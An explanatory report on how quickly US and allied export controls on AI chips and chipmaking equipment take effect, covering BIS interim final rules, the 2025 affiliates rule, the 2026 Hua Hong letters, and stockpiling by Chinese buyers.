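Most agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these requirements, so BIS can issue an "interim final rule", putting it into effect first and inviting comments afterwards. The Act also exempts BIS from the provisions companies usually rely on to challenge an agency's rules in court.

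An earlier export law had much the same exemption, according to ACUS, the federal agency that advises on government procedure. But Congress also stated its intent that, where practicable, officials should propose export rules and hear comments before the rules took effect, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The 2018 law's section on procedure contains no such statement.

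The president must still notify two congressional committees before any change to the export regulations and explain the reasons. Some people outside the administration therefore learn of a rule before it takes effect, though far fewer than with a public draft.

BIS has varied how much time it gives companies before its rules apply. Its January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of its provisions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement, which restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, took effect three days after its release, and comments are due by January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

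### Why allied governments take longer

Japanese ministries normally have to invite comments on a draft rule for at least 30 days. In the European Union, the Commission can amend the common list of controlled goods, but the European Parliament and the member governments then have at least two months to object. A member state can act alone on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did with ASML's scanners. Dutch drafting guidelines normally call for two months between a rule's publication and its effective date, and ASML's customers had that long in the summer of 2023.

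These procedures explain only part of the delay. Dutch ministers can make exceptions, and in September 2024 they gave one day's notice. By then, twenty months had passed since the understanding with the United States and Japan, so most of that time must have gone into deciding what to restrict.

If allies wanted their export controls to start on the same day, the faster governments would have to wait for the slowest. Chinese firms could use that time to buy from suppliers in all of those countries, unless the governments kept the plan secret. Secrecy would be difficult because the affected companies have to inform their shareholders, as ASML did in January 2023.

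Imposing controls before allies do also has drawbacks. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that toolmakers outside the United States substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers. CSIS argues that such half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including more Chinese investment in substitutes, and few of the benefits. The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline is meant to make allies move faster, but it puts Washington in dispute with the Dutch government.

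### The affiliates rule

BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies is the clearest example of a rule that took effect immediately. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could set up new firms to buy for them, and that it would have to find and list each one.

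The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the export restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company at least half owned by them. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so if one owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, the restrictions apply to that firm and to any other foreign company it owns at least half of.

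The rule took effect on 29 September, the day BIS released it. Goods already on their way to a port could continue if they arrived by 29 October. A temporary licence allowed some other trade for about two months, mainly within allied and partner countries or with joint ventures that had a partner from the United States or one of those countries. A purchasing company in China wholly owned by a listed chipmaker could use only the allowance for goods in transit.

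Even so, some buyers probably saw the rule coming. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that it followed months of speculation. The rule's docket number begins with 250509, which looks like the date 9 May 2025. If it is, officials were working on the rule more than four months before its release.

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks before it was suspended. On 9 October, China announced broad export controls on rare earths. Its commerce ministry said they followed a series of American measures, including adding Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, but did not explicitly call them a response, according to TRT World's *Beijing blames US for raising trade tensions, defends rare earth curbs*. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its new controls in exchange (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The Treasury Secretary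 first announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October (ArentFox Schiff, 2025), and BIS formally suspended the rule from 10 November.

BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, in line with the trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Although the rule took effect without notice, its suspension gives affiliates of listed companies 14 months in total to buy goods that only the ownership test would bar them from buying. They also know when the suspension is due to end, although Washington could change the date again.

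### The Hua Hong letters

BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter instead of writing a rule. In late April 2026, the Commerce Department ordered at least a handful of suppliers to stop shipping certain tools and materials to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Reuters' sources believed that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients.

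American officials thought the two sites might make China's most advanced chips. One is Fab 6 in Shanghai, where Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, Huali, advertises 28- and 22-nanometre production. The other, 8a, is not on Huali's website, and sources believed it was still under construction.

Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process, which only SMIC had in China at the time. The company was developing the process at Fab 6 with support from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and aimed to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

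The letters came within two months of Reuters' March report, which left little time for a rush of new orders. But Huali had begun its 7-nanometre research in 2025 and could have been buying tools for it since then. The letters probably did more harm to 8a, which still needed equipment, than to Fab 6, which already had a production line.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they covered everything American toolmakers ship, including from their overseas subsidiaries. Leaving out the subsidiaries could create a large gap, because China now imports far more chipmaking equipment from Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have factories, than directly from the United States. Toolmakers have known about this difference since at least 2020, when KLA's chief executive told investors that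 he expected a new American rule to affect the tools KLA made in California, and pointed out that the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore, according to CSIS.

Neither the Commerce Department nor the toolmakers have published the letters, so it is unclear whether they cover these shipments. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, and Hua Hong may be able to find replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers. The Commerce Department turned its 2022 letters to toolmakers and chip companies into rules that applied more widely, but it has not always done so under Trump.

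### Narrower allowances for existing orders

Exempting only goods already in transit, as in the affiliates rule, leaves much less room for stockpiling than TSMC got in 2020 or HBM sellers got in 2024, because a buyer can't add to a shipment that has already left.

The choice of which shipments to exempt from a new rule matters most when a seller has a large stock ready to ship. If Patel and colleagues are right that 7 million memory stacks reached China in the four weeks after the HBM rule, exempting only goods already in transit would have kept out most of them.

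Allowing less time for buying may leave sellers with goods nobody else wants. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and commitments after the April 2025 letter. But the loss depends more on demand elsewhere than on how much time the government allows. The October 2023 controls took effect suddenly but did Nvidia little immediate harm, because other customers were waiting for its chips. Samsung would have found it harder to sell its HBM2E elsewhere.

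A government can reduce these losses by making the allowance depend on the buyer, as the affiliates rule did for allied countries and joint ventures. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a 90-day transition period. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to use that time to check whether their current arrangements need a licence.

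### Limits on machines instead of buyers

The Commerce Department had to work out what Hua Hong was doing at two factories before it could restrict them. A country-wide limit based on what a machine can do avoids that step. Fedasiuk and Torres propose setting the limit by measurable properties, such as a scanner's aperture, wavelength and overlay, so that officials would no longer have to judge a buyer's stated purpose or prove that someone intended to misuse the tool. The House committee would go further and cover all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in modern chip factories.

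Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge that Chinese firms could import scanner parts and assemble them in China. They think this would be much harder than buying a complete scanner, and suggest restricting the most important parts later.

Deciding where to set the limit is a bigger difficulty. The first Dutch rule used a technical test, but it left out the NXT:1980i, which Chinese firms then bought in large numbers. A stricter limit would also stop sales to factories that make only ordinary chips. That would cost toolmakers more revenue, and Fedasiuk and Torres expect friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China.

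A country-wide limit doesn't by itself give buyers less notice. It may even increase stockpiling, because every Chinese chipmaker has a reason to buy early, including those that never expected BIS to list them.

### Caps while governments negotiate

If governments can't agree on a ban quickly, they could limit how much buyers get in the meantime. BIS already caps shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China, but it introduced that cap when it loosened a restriction. In the cases described here, no government used a cap to limit purchases before a ban.

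The Netherlands could cap scanner sales to China without a new law, because it already decides on every licence for an NXT:1980i. At the recent pace of about 90 a year, China could import 100 to 120 immersion scanners between the introduction of the MATCH Act and the earliest dates the Act could stop ASML's sales. A cap at half that pace would reduce imports by 50 to 60 scanners and leave ASML about half the revenue from these sales.

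A cap works only if buying surges. A cap based on China's usual share of Nvidia's sales would have changed little in 2023, because that share hardly rose. A cap would also confirm that officials were considering a ban. The Chinese government could direct the permitted machines to the factories that needed them most. The Dutch government might find a temporary cap easier to accept than a ban, but it would still have to restrict ASML before agreeing on the final policy.

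### Mistakes and friction

Rules that take effect immediately can confuse the companies that have to follow them. According to the first version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), the affiliates rule would generally take effect 60 days after publication. The bureau corrected this to "immediately effective". The rule itself gives two different expiry dates for its temporary licence, 28 November and 1 December.

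Exporters also had no time to find out who owned their customers. The law firm Fenwick noted that this was a problem for businesses without ready access to ownership records. BIS expected only about 250 additional licence applications in the first year, but that number excludes customer checks that found no licence was needed. An exporter can be liable for a violation even if it didn't know who owned the customer.

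However, haste may not have caused the errors if BIS had been working on the rule since May. Public comments also might not have prevented the worst loophole in the October 2022 controls, because Nvidia would have had little reason to tell BIS that slowing the A100's connections would get around the limit. Comments are more useful for finding unclear wording and unintended effects. BIS asked for comments after issuing the affiliates rule but did not consider them in either suspension.

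Sudden rules can also hurt companies in friendly countries. Under the November 2026 rule, Israel-based designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says they will face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. BIS limited this kind of disruption in December 2024 by largely exempting exporters in allied countries, but that left the timing to their governments.

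Allies sometimes still cooperate after the United States acts first. The Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i ten months after BIS imposed its own requirement on them. But the Dutch government could present this as regaining control over a Dutch company, which may have made the change easier to accept than a new American demand.

### Does surprise lead to permanent stockpiles?

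Another objection is that sudden controls lead Chinese firms to hold large reserves of everything they can still buy. A firm that expects four months' warning can wait for it before ordering, but a firm that expects none has to keep a reserve all the time, including of products that no government ever restricts.

Such reserves would be expensive for some products. At the illustrative costs used earlier, holding a million $12,000 accelerators would cost $4.8 billion a year, mostly because they become outdated, and holding 80 scanners would cost about €480 million. But scanner buyers gain little from warnings, because they have to order long before they know what a government will restrict.

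The objection is therefore strongest for cheap items that sellers can deliver quickly and that keep their value, such as spare parts and some kinds of memory. Surprise is more useful for controls on accelerators, because buyers can stock up after a warning but can't easily afford a permanent reserve.

Chinese firms also prepared for controls long before BIS began using letters often. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project. According to CSIS, no significant American controls applied to the company at the time.

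Chinese orders after the sudden H20 restriction don't show whether surprise controls reduce stockpiling, because Beijing's limits and the shortage of Nvidia's chips also affected those orders. Comparing Chinese inventories before and after a surprise control would provide better evidence, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### Permitted sales, research and Chinese substitutes

Some critics of the controls think it is better to keep selling, because the revenue pays for Western research and Chinese customers have less reason to develop substitutes.

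The research argument assumes that toolmakers can't replace their Chinese sales. According to CSIS, ASML's finance chief said in July 2024 that the company plans around worldwide demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. Some toolmakers acknowledged to the House Select Committee on the CCP that they didn't need the Chinese market for long-term growth. The argument is weak while ASML is short of capacity, but it would have been stronger in 2023, when Chinese firms took machines that other customers had postponed.

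CSIS points out that China was already planning domestic substitutes three years before the American controls that began with ZTE. Its official 2015 roadmap aimed for domestic immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. China also came to dominate equipment for making solar cells, although the United States had never restricted it. Continued sales therefore do not guarantee that Chinese firms will keep buying foreign machines.

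Stockpiles of foreign tools may slow the switch to Chinese ones. CSIS suggests that they temporarily reduced the growth in demand for Chinese tools, which would help explain why research spending at the largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew more slowly after 2021. Their share of the Chinese market has since grown quickly, as controls tightened and Beijing pressed factories to buy local tools.

A longer buying window may therefore take some orders from Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, which benefits their foreign competitors. This benefit is much smaller for immersion scanners because no Chinese model was ready for production in 2023 or 2024. The scanners that Chinese factories bought from ASML in those years added to their capacity without taking many sales from a Chinese rival.
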